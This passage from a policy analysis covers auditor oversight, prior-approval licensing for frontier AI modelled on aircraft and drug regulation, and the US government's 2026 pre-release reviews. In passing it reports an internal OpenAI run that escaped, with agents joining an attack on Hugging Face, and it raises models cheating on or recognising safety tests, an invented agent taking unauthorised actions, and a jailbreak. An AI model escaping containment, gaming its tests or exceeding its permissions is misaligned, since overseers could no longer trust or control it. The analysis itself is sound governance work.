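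Fear of lawsuits could make the shortage worse. An auditor is usually much smaller than the company it examines, and a critical report might lower that company's share price. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who follow good practice in good faith, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

### Overseeing auditors and licensing verifiers

An overseer of auditors could address several of these problems. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI. It would write standards for the government to approve, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious failures. It could check an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with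 the same access. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from capturing it.

Such a body would need a law to give it real power, and that could take years. It would also have very little to enforce at first, because AI auditors still disagree about how to measure basic risks, whereas accountants have detailed rules on what counts as a correct set of accounts. Early on, it could judge auditors' independence and record-keeping much more easily than their conclusions. Until the body exists, insurers and large customers can demand better audits, and governments can refuse to buy systems that lack them.

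Some proposals would have the government set the level of risk that developers must stay below and give private institutions the job of working out how to achieve it. In one version, each developer would choose a licensed verifier, follow its requirements and submit to its checks, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than a public agency and update their methods faster. But developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient verifier, so the government would need to inspect the verifiers' work or assign verifiers itself. It would also have to set a risk level that somebody could measure, since no test can confirm that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million.

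A government might also protect developers from some lawsuits as a reward for submitting to audits. Brundage and colleagues think the case for this is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model and the developer couldn't have prevented it even with the best available safeguards. They warn that giving broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by an unqualified auditor would leave almost everyone worse off.

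## Running a prior-approval procedure step by step

In most arrangements, a developer can release a model even if an auditor finds that its safeguards don't work. Under prior approval, the project can't go ahead unless an authority consents, so the developer has to convince the authority. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* is the fullest design for applying prior approval to frontier models. He based it mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and he imagines a new federal agency running it.

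### From application to recall

The procedure starts with an informal discussion in which the developer tells the agency what it wants to build and they consider which features will be hard to prove safe. This stage ends when the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Projects below the computing threshold normally leave the procedure at this point, though the agency can keep a project with an unusual design in it.

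A developer above the threshold then has to apply for a training authorisation. The application describes the model, the training data, the timetable, the safety measures, and the security of the data center. The developer must also predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. Developers can save and test copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so the agency can later compare each prediction with a result. The predictions also determine how much protection the run needs. Salvador expects developers to forecast carefully, because a developer that guesses too high pays for security it doesn't need, and one that guesses too low may have its run paused. A board of independent specialists and agency officials examines the application.

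While the model trains, inspectors check that the developer is following its plan. If a checkpoint result falls outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its later predictions and may have to strengthen its security. In an extreme case, the board can pause the run. Meanwhile, the agency draws up the certification basis, a list of requirements the model must meet before anyone may use it. The developer writes a matching plan that names an experiment for each requirement. In aviation, such requirements are very exact. For example, emergency lighting must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

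After training, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, including its internals. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones, and can add its own secret tests. If the model passes, the agency issues a deployment card that says where and how the developer may use it. Any other use is unlawful, including use by the developer's own employees, so the procedure covers internal deployment, which many laws based on release do not.

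The approval has no expiry date. The developer must report incidents, retest the model periodically and notify the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem. The agency can inspect or fine the developer, and it can suspend or revoke the approval.

| Gate | What the developer must prove | Evidence | If the agency stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing report | How much computing it plans to use | The design and planned number of operations | Training remains unlawful above the threshold |
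| Training authorisation | That its predictions are reasonable and its protections are in place | Results from earlier models, inspections of the data center | Training may not begin |
| Checkpoints | That the model is developing as predicted | Test scores during training | Training continues |
| Certification basis and plan | That its experiments would test every requirement | The two documents and the finished model | The final review may not begin |
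| Compliance finding | That the model meets every requirement | Experiments, written arguments, the agency's own tests | Nobody may use the model |
| After approval | That it is keeping to the conditions | Incident reports, new tests, inspections | The model stays in use |

The burden of proof is on the developer at each gate, but between gates the agency has to find a reason to act. If the agency does nothing, new projects stay blocked and approved ones continue. Letting approved projects continue by default is risky during training, when a surprising result may need a quick response. The law could instead require a run to pause automatically whenever a checkpoint score exceeds the predicted range, until the board clears it to resume.

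*Certified Safe* sets no deadline for the agency at any gate, so the agency could take two years to decide without breaking any rule. A developer that misses its own milestones, by contrast, may have to wait longer for a decision.

### The clock and the default

American drug law shows how much depends on deadlines and on what happens when an agency misses one. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

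Under the 1938 law, however, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened, as a history by the FDA explains. The agency received over 6,000 applications in the first nine years, according to FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. At that rate, about 110 applications would have been in their 60-day period at any one time, and a drug could reach the market because an official had fallen behind.

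Thalidomide nearly went on sale in the United States. When a company applied to sell it there in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was inadequate. She had to use a technicality to keep the drug off the American market, repeatedly declaring the application incomplete to restart the 60-day review period. The delay lasted long enough for doctors abroad to link the drug to severe birth defects. *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, gives an estimate of 20,000 children born with deformities worldwide.

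In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's affirmative approval for a new drug, whereas earlier its application would have taken effect by itself (Supreme Court of the United States, 1973). A late decision now kept the drug off the market. This new default mattered more than the extra time to refuse a drug, though *Certified Safe* describes the change as giving the FDA 180 days to do so instead of 60.

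If the agency doesn't respond to an application for a frontier model, the application should count as refused, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights. The drawback is that an agency with this default has less reason to hurry, and a hostile one could block a project without explaining why. A deadline is therefore still useful. Once it passes, the law could require the agency to give the developer written reasons and let the developer ask a court to order a decision. The law should also limit how often the agency can pause the deadline by asking for more information. Otherwise, the agency could use Kelsey's method to delay a sound application forever.

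Reviews can get faster even when refusal is the default. The median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, although the FDA was approving more of them. But 11 months is still a long time for a frontier model, which rivals may overtake before a regulator decides.

### Where the comparison with aircraft and drugs breaks down

Salvador's design takes most of its documents from aircraft certification, including the certification basis and the extra requirements for unusual features. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the FAA approves an aircraft's design separately from the manufacture of copies. The design approval corresponds to approving a model, and the manufacturing approval roughly corresponds to certifying the data centers that train and run it.

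The idea of gates during development comes from drug approval. A company needs permission before it tests a drug on people, and it agrees with the FDA in advance on which outcomes the trial will measure. Trials typically grow from fewer than 100 people to as many as 3,000 as the evidence improves. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that a gate works best once a risk can be identified but before it can spread.

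The comparison is weakest on what counts as safe. For commercial space launches, the FAA caps the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001. Aviation has a standard of one in a billion for catastrophic failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

Choosing a number would not be enough, because someone would have to show that a model meets it. If a model completes n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A limit of one in a billion would therefore take

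3 ÷ 10^-9 = 3 billion tests without a failure.

Making the tests resemble real use is much harder than running enough of them, since computers running a thousand tests a second could finish in five weeks. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Nobody knows how to divide an AI model into independent parts with known failure rates.

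Models also change much faster than aircraft or drugs. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical software by letting a company describe certain changes in advance and make them later without a new approval, though a new use needs a new application. A frontier developer could similarly get advance permission to tighten filters, but not to give the model new tools. But small changes add up. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how the FDA lets some devices through faster because they resemble approved ones, and how successive devices have drifted away from the use it originally approved. An AI agency should compare each new version with the one it fully tested, as well as with the previous version.

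A drug also has a stated purpose and a defined group of patients, while one customer may use a frontier model to write a poem and another may use it to control a factory. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that FDA-style approval suits finished applications best, because identifying every possible harm from the underlying model may be intractable. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk might be a better guide for such models. *Certified Safe* replies that rules for applications would miss theft of the model and its use inside the company that built it. Both arguments are sound, and an agency could reconcile them by reviewing the model only for dangers that arise in any setting, such as hacking, while medical regulators judge its use in hospitals. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly recommends one approval gate for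 the model and another for critical or high-risk applications.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* asserts that an AI scheme would "necessarily" be more flexible than earlier approval regimes. That seems too optimistic, because flexibility depends on whether the law lets the agency update its requirements without asking the legislature, and on whether the agency has enough staff to do so.

### One application from first meeting to suspension

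Suppose a country adopts the design and adds deadlines. The agency has 60 days to decide on a training application and 180 days for the final review, and if it misses either deadline, approval is denied. Thornbury, the invented developer from earlier sections, wants to build a larger model and offer it as an agent that does office work online.

Thornbury first meets the agency on January 11, 2027. On February 1 it reports that it plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations, which puts the project above the threshold.

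Thornbury applies for a training authorisation on March 1. It predicts that the model will score 35 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill halfway through training and 60 at the end, give or take 6 points. On April 12 the agency asks for missing evidence that the model won't be able to reach the internet during training. The review period pauses for 14 days while Thornbury provides the evidence, so the deadline moves from April 30 to May 14. The agency consents on May 10. If the agency had missed the deadline, Thornbury would still have had to wait, but it could have demanded reasons.

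Training starts on May 17. At the halfway checkpoint on July 26, the model scores 45, above the predicted maximum of 41. Thornbury now expects a final score of 75. Its authorisation is still valid, so the run continues until the board pauses it on July 28. The board lets training resume on August 18, after Thornbury has improved its security.

Training ends on October 25, and by November 12 the agency and Thornbury have settled on 40 requirements. One of them, a response to the unexpected hacking skill, requires Thornbury to show with 95% confidence that the agent takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 realistic office tasks with internet access.

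Thornbury submits its results on January 10, 2028, which gives the agency until July 8. The agent took an unauthorised action in 3 of 6,000 tasks. That is 0.5 per 1,000, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 per 1,000. Because the burden of proof is on Thornbury, the uncertainty counts against it. The company could run more tests, but the agency's secret tests have meanwhile found 8 unauthorised actions in 2,000 tasks, or 4 per 1,000. On March 20 the agency tells Thornbury that the model has met 39 requirements and failed one.

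Thornbury can retrain the model or ask for a narrower approval. After retraining, it would have to repeat a large sample of the experiments for all 40 requirements. It chooses the narrower approval, under which the agent may read any website but needs the customer's permission to submit or change anything. In 6,000 new tasks chosen by the agency, the agent takes one unauthorised action. The agency can be 95% confident that the rate of unauthorised actions is below 0.8 per 1,000 tasks, and it approves the restricted agent on May 15.

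If the agency had been too busy to finish its review, the outcome would have depended on the default. Thornbury could have launched the unrestricted agent after July 8 under a rule like the 1938 drug law, despite the failed requirement, but would have had to keep waiting under a rule like the 1962 law, even if the model had met all 40 requirements.

On September 4, Thornbury discovers that some customers have set their software to grant the agent permission automatically, and that the agent has sent several false forms to public offices. Thornbury reports this the next day. On September 7, the agency suspends approval for the agent but lets customers keep using the model as a chatbot. The suspension works because Thornbury hosts the model and can switch the agent off.

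Approval came nearly seven months after training ended. At the pace of releases in 2026, a real developer would probably consider this schedule ruinous unless its competitors had to follow it too.

### Approving training or release

An agency that approves a release can examine a finished model, while one that approves training has to rely on predictions and the developer's record. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore puts its main approval step before release and asks only for advance notice and information about large training runs. *Certified Safe* proposes approval at both points, mainly because someone can steal a model before its release, though it allows for a first version that covers only release.

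*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a gradual route. Developers would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. This would give the agency time to learn, but it depends on serious danger arriving slowly enough for the agency to add each step.

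The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal work strengthened the case for acting before release. It is less clear that requiring approval before training would have prevented such failures. OpenAI had a safety case for the run that escaped in September. An agency might well have accepted it after only reading the document, but might have found the fault if it had insisted on a demonstration of the automatic shutdown.

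Authorisation to train a model should depend more on tests of its containment than on predictions of its abilities. Inspectors can test network barriers and off switches before a run begins. Predictions are still useful for spotting surprises, but the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining may have made them harder to get right.

### How the procedure can fail

Salvador considers the list of requirements perhaps the most serious weakness of his own design. A model could meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and author of a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise this problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* discusses at length. They warn that regulators may assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones. A list written in 2024 would probably have covered whether a model could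 carry out a cyberattack, but it might not have covered whether the model would attack another company to cheat on its own safety test.

Safety cases have improved matters somewhat since 2024. Because a safety case covers the whole system, the developer can't ignore a danger just because it isn't on the agency's list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks now require companies to give their reasons for a deployment. Even OpenAI's failed safety case in September had some value, because the company had written down its assumptions and could later identify the false one. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests starting with lighter approval requirements and stronger transparency, so that the regulator can learn which requirements matter. This approach is sensible for ordinary harms, but it is a poor way to learn about a danger that might be irreversible.

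Unreliable tests are a separate problem, because even a perfect list is useless if the experiments give false reassurance. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works with "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI doesn't yet offer. Products can also defeat tests, as when Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

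Testing has improved since 2024 because outside testers now run longer, more realistic exercises, some of which have exposed serious misbehavior. But models' awareness of being tested has made good results harder to trust. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* also reports the institute's conclusion that evaluations alone can't establish a product's safety. An approval agency should therefore give a failed test more weight than a passed one and ask what would limit the damage if the tests were wrong.

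The danger of overloading the regulator with applications has grown. *Certified Safe* expected only a few applications at a time, because developers then released a new generation of models every one to two years. They now release models much more often, and a fixed threshold would cover more of them every year. The FAA's aircraft certification service has over 1,400 staff, and the FDA has about 18,000. An AI agency would need far fewer, but it would have to recruit from a small group of specialists whom developers can pay much more. If each application occupied ten specialists for six months, 40 applications a year would need 200 specialists.

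An overloaded agency will be tempted to let applicants check themselves. *Certified Safe* suggests saving staff by having trusted developers run automated tests for the agency. The FAA has long allowed selected employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can go wrong. A single faulty sensor could cause a flight-control system to push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the plane from a requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US fraud conspiracy charge.

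This history weakens one of the main arguments for the design. *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's excellent record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but that figure leaves out both of the plane's crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a drug company has a strong incentive to keep the regulator's trust because it needs a steady stream of approvals. Salvador thinks frontier developers are in a similar position because their models go out of date quickly, whereas an aircraft maker needs new approvals less often. The need for repeated approvals should discourage routine cheating. But if one model could give a developer a decisive lead, the developer might value approval of that model more than the agency's future goodwill.

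The agency will probably have to delegate some experiments to developers, since even a well-funded agency can't run them all. Repeating a random sample is more likely to catch widespread fraud than a single false result. If a developer falsifies 5 of 100 results and the agency repeats 20 experiments at random, it has a 68% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. If the developer falsifies only the most important result, the chance falls to 20%. The agency should always repeat the few experiments that matter most and sample the rest. Developers can run tests and collect data, but only the agency's own staff should decide which requirements apply, whether to waive one, and whether the model has passed.

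## Judging approval without a statute: the United States in 2026

A procedure like the one in *Certified Safe* needs a law to create the agency, the gates and the deadlines. In the summer of 2026, the US government controlled the release of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI without such a law. Officials relied on export rules, private requests and an executive order that expressly stated that it did not create a licensing system.

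### From Claude Mythos to the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding security flaws in software, which could help banks repair their systems or criminals break into them. The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the AI industry, but the announcement led it to draft an order on advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for government review. Trump rejected it over fears that it would stifle innovation, and his former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

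Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Developers may ask the government whether a model counts as "covered", which depends on a classified test of its hacking ability. They may then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days. Developers and officials together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court.

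The 30-day period precedes release to trusted partners rather than to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer could therefore follow the order and still wait far longer than 30 days for a public launch.

Ten days later, the government used a much blunter tool, an export control directive. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the public model built on it. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to the *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy,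 a non-profit that later sued for the government's records, the company had 90 minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day but changed course at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. News that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" came on July 8, and GPT-5.6 launched the next day.

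| Model | Start of the restriction | Partial access | End of the restriction | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | None | July 1, when public access returned | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 26, for selected defenders | June 30, when the controls ended | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, the planned public launch | June 26, for about 20 companies | July 9, at the public launch | 13 days |

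These delays were short, all under the 30 days in the order. The uncertainty was harder on the companies, because neither could look up in advance how long it would wait or what would end the wait.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that it was ready but declined to describe it. The official reportedly conceded that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did show it to selected technology companies.

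Protect Democracy requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on September 1. The first release was 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced some of those pages, which were almost entirely blacked out. On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

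The government did have to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework was complete. The latest is from September 17. So officials were deciding who could have early access to new models before they had a finished procedure, and they continued to do so afterwards.

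Two of the government's explanations are odd. It withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to classified information, but the official in August had reportedly treated the framework as unclassified. Perhaps someone classified it later, or the official was wrong. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the system, the government pointed to a May 24 draft of the executive order but withheld that draft too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

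Other basic facts are missing. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework had anything to do with Anthropic's decision to bypass the UK AI Security Institute with Mythos 5.1.

### How a voluntary review became hard to refuse

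The executive order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. The pressure to take part came from powers the government already had. After June 12, every developer knew that officials could take a model offline within hours, without first publishing a rule or going to court.

Suppose Thornbury, the invented developer from earlier sections, can either delay a launch by 13 days at the government's request or launch at once and risk a 19-day withdrawal. If a day of delay costs as much as a day of withdrawal, waiting makes sense only when the chance of a withdrawal is above

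13 ÷ 19 ≈ 68%.

But losing a model that customers already rely on is much worse than launching it late. If each day of withdrawal costs five times as much, the figure falls to

13 ÷ (5 × 19) ≈ 14%.

Officials don't need to threaten Thornbury, or even to have decided what they would do. A modest chance of a shutdown is enough.

Developers had more to fear than export controls. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center argues that the dispute showed other developers how far the administration would go against a company that refused its demands.

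Cooperation didn't reliably protect companies from a shutdown either. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before launch, but the directive came anyway. Companies have less reason to volunteer for a review that can't give them that protection, though refusing still looked riskier than taking part.

Companies may also see benefits in the arrangement. Just Security suggests that the leading developers gain the government's endorsement and some protection from competitors. An OpenAI executive gave a less cynical reason for wanting mandatory evaluations, telling Politico that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. Both motives could be real. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that fear drove OpenAI's decision, but no public document shows that anyone threatened the company over GPT-5.6.

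### Testing the "de facto licensing" label

Critics on the right and left both described de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation called the order a de facto involuntary approval regime in June, and the Center for American Progress described "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" after the framework was complete. Prior approval, strictly defined, makes a stage of a project unlawful until an authority consents. De facto licensing has the same effect on releases, though no law requires approval. Some events of 2026 fit these definitions better than others.

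From June 12 to June 30, legally binding controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the two models without an export licence. But the restriction covered only those two models and, in Fable's case, began after release, so it was closer to a product recall than to an approval procedure.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of de facto licensing. No known rule prohibited a public launch on June 26, yet OpenAI held back until the administration agreed. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its preview partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved it. The withheld messages about "cleared" partners support Axios's account. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the case also answered whether Anthropic had been a special target or the first example of a general policy.

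The framework's "voluntary" label is harder to test for the period after July. Nobody outside the system knows whether the government has refused a release since then, or whether a developer has gone ahead without asking. Officials were still clearing trusted partners in September, but that isn't the same as deciding when the public gets a model. One public launch over officials' objections, with no retaliation, would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary.

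Readings based on the order's text reach different conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes oversight that stops short of licensing and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the order as a foundation for a future mandatory system, because the government will finally have its own way to measure when a model becomes dangerous. Both describe the formal arrangement fairly, but in practice developers had much less choice than the text suggests.

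Even at its strictest, the control applied only to giving models to outsiders, not to internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### The security case and emergency powers

The government's main argument is that if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders need to find and fix them before attackers get the same model. The order singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can't easily pay for their own experts. When Mythos 5 returned, defenders got it first, consistent with this argument. But the controls ended only four days later, which gave hospitals very little time to repair anything.

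Officials may also know things that developers don't, such as which systems a foreign government is trying to break into. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to sensors, lasers and other technologies that have both civilian and military uses and that governments have long wanted to control early. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department's two weeks of work had kept America in the lead "while safeguarding our security".

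Some of the administration's critics accept that a government needs an emergency power of this kind. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic objected to the directive but repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

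The case for such a power is strong because dangerous abilities can become apparent after a launch, and no legislature can respond within hours. The June directive showed that a government can get a model withdrawn that quickly, as long as the developer hosts it.

It is less clear whether the government can judge models well. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the testing process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Research Service says that the order provided no new money, and that a federal store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

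### What the companies said and what the reviews found

Almost everything the public knows about the danger in Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The company said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this method turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

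If this account is right, the directive was a poor decision. As Anthropic argued, every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. But the government may have had evidence that it didn't share, and it has never published its own account.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. DW described one of them as proactively detecting and addressing security problems. Anthropic had promised strong monitoring at launch, so it was presumably doing much of this already. The commitments may have fixed a real weakness or given both sides a way to end an embarrassing dispute.

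Even less is public about GPT-5.6. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the government had raised concerns about cybersecurity risks. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and strengthening its protections before the preview. Neither the government nor OpenAI has published a flaw found during the extra 13 days or a safeguard that OpenAI changed as a result. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The company said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and developers.

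The response to the Hugging Face attack makes this silence harder to excuse. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that about 700 of the agents took part. Protect Democracy points out that developers now fixing such faults can't know whether the government's review tests for them. Officials have to protect more secrets than OpenAI does, but a short summary of each finding, published after the fault is fixed, would reveal much less than OpenAI's report did.

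### Objections from left and right

The most widely shared complaint is that no standard has been published. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asks for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The signatories accept that some passages may have to stay secret, and Protect Democracy says it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks. Both requests are narrow enough that the security argument, which justifies keeping test questions and attack methods secret, barely applies to them.

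Companies also have no clear way to appeal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no statutory basis. The government avoids this problem when it makes a request instead, because a company that complies voluntarily has no order to challenge. Anthropic did receive an order, but a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the 19 days Fable was offline. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the usual court review of agency action, which leaves a company with few arguments besides constitutional ones.

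When officials use their discretion in secret, they can more easily play favourites without being detected. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while clearing a rival in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that anything like these hypothetical cases happened. The treatment of Anthropic raised more concrete suspicions because of the company's fight with the Pentagon, though allies of the administration denied a connection. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that the government was not simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline after launching. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether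 the models deserved different treatment.

Officials could also use control over releases to control what models say. The administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added to the concern by saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), though he may only have meant security. The White House seemed to recognise the danger. In a post quoted by King & Spalding, it denied overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections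 into any licensing system.

Companies that have read the rules have an advantage over those that haven't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from the preview. A developer that knows the criteria can plan its launch date and prepare for the tests. Its customers may benefit too, since the government says it draws the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. A business that buys from a small supplier could therefore get the new model later than its competitors.

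The big developers also suffered all the known delays, and officials reportedly told companies that they wouldn't test open-weight models for now. Many small developers therefore face no review. But a growing company whose next model might be covered has no way to prepare, and it may have to hire well-connected lawyers to find out what the rules are.

Another objection, more common on the right, is that the restrictions help China. Risk analysts at RANE (2026) warned in June that the restrictions could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win in foreign markets. A delay of two or three weeks is unlikely to end the United States' technical lead. The damage to trust may last longer, because a foreign hospital or bank that lost Fable overnight has a good reason to consider a model that Washington can't switch off.

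### Checks for a fair system

An approval system should first publish its criteria. A developer that officials left out of the August preview should be able to work out from a public document whether its model needs review, what it must submit, who decides and how a business becomes a trusted partner. The test questions and passing scores can stay secret. The American system fails this check, although publishing most of a seven-page document would bring it much closer to passing.

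Written reasons would have improved the decision on Fable. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and a letter that gave no specifics. If officials had needed to write down why the model was dangerous, they would have had to answer the claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. They could give the developer the technical evidence in confidence and publish a summary once the flaw was fixed. The public record should also include how many of each company's models officials reviewed, delayed and refused, because favouritism shows up in the pattern of decisions.

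Time limits need to cover every stage. The order limits only the first period of government access and sets no limit on the trusted-partner period. An emergency suspension should also expire unless officials renew it with new reasons. Under a 14-day limit in June, Commerce would have had to explain why it was restoring some customers' access to Mythos 5, the model more capable at hacking, while keeping Fable 5 offline for everyone.

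Finally, a court must be able to review the decision in time for its ruling to make a difference. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy alone is no reason to exclude them. American law already sets a demanding standard for officials who approve speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor either to license a film within a short fixed period or to go to court and justify the ban. Applied to AI, this rule would put the burden of suing on the government, because a developer that needs approval for its next model will hesitate to sue over the current one. The law should treat an official request to delay a release as an order, since the government could otherwise avoid judicial review by making requests instead.

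## Judging approval rules in force in China and the European Union

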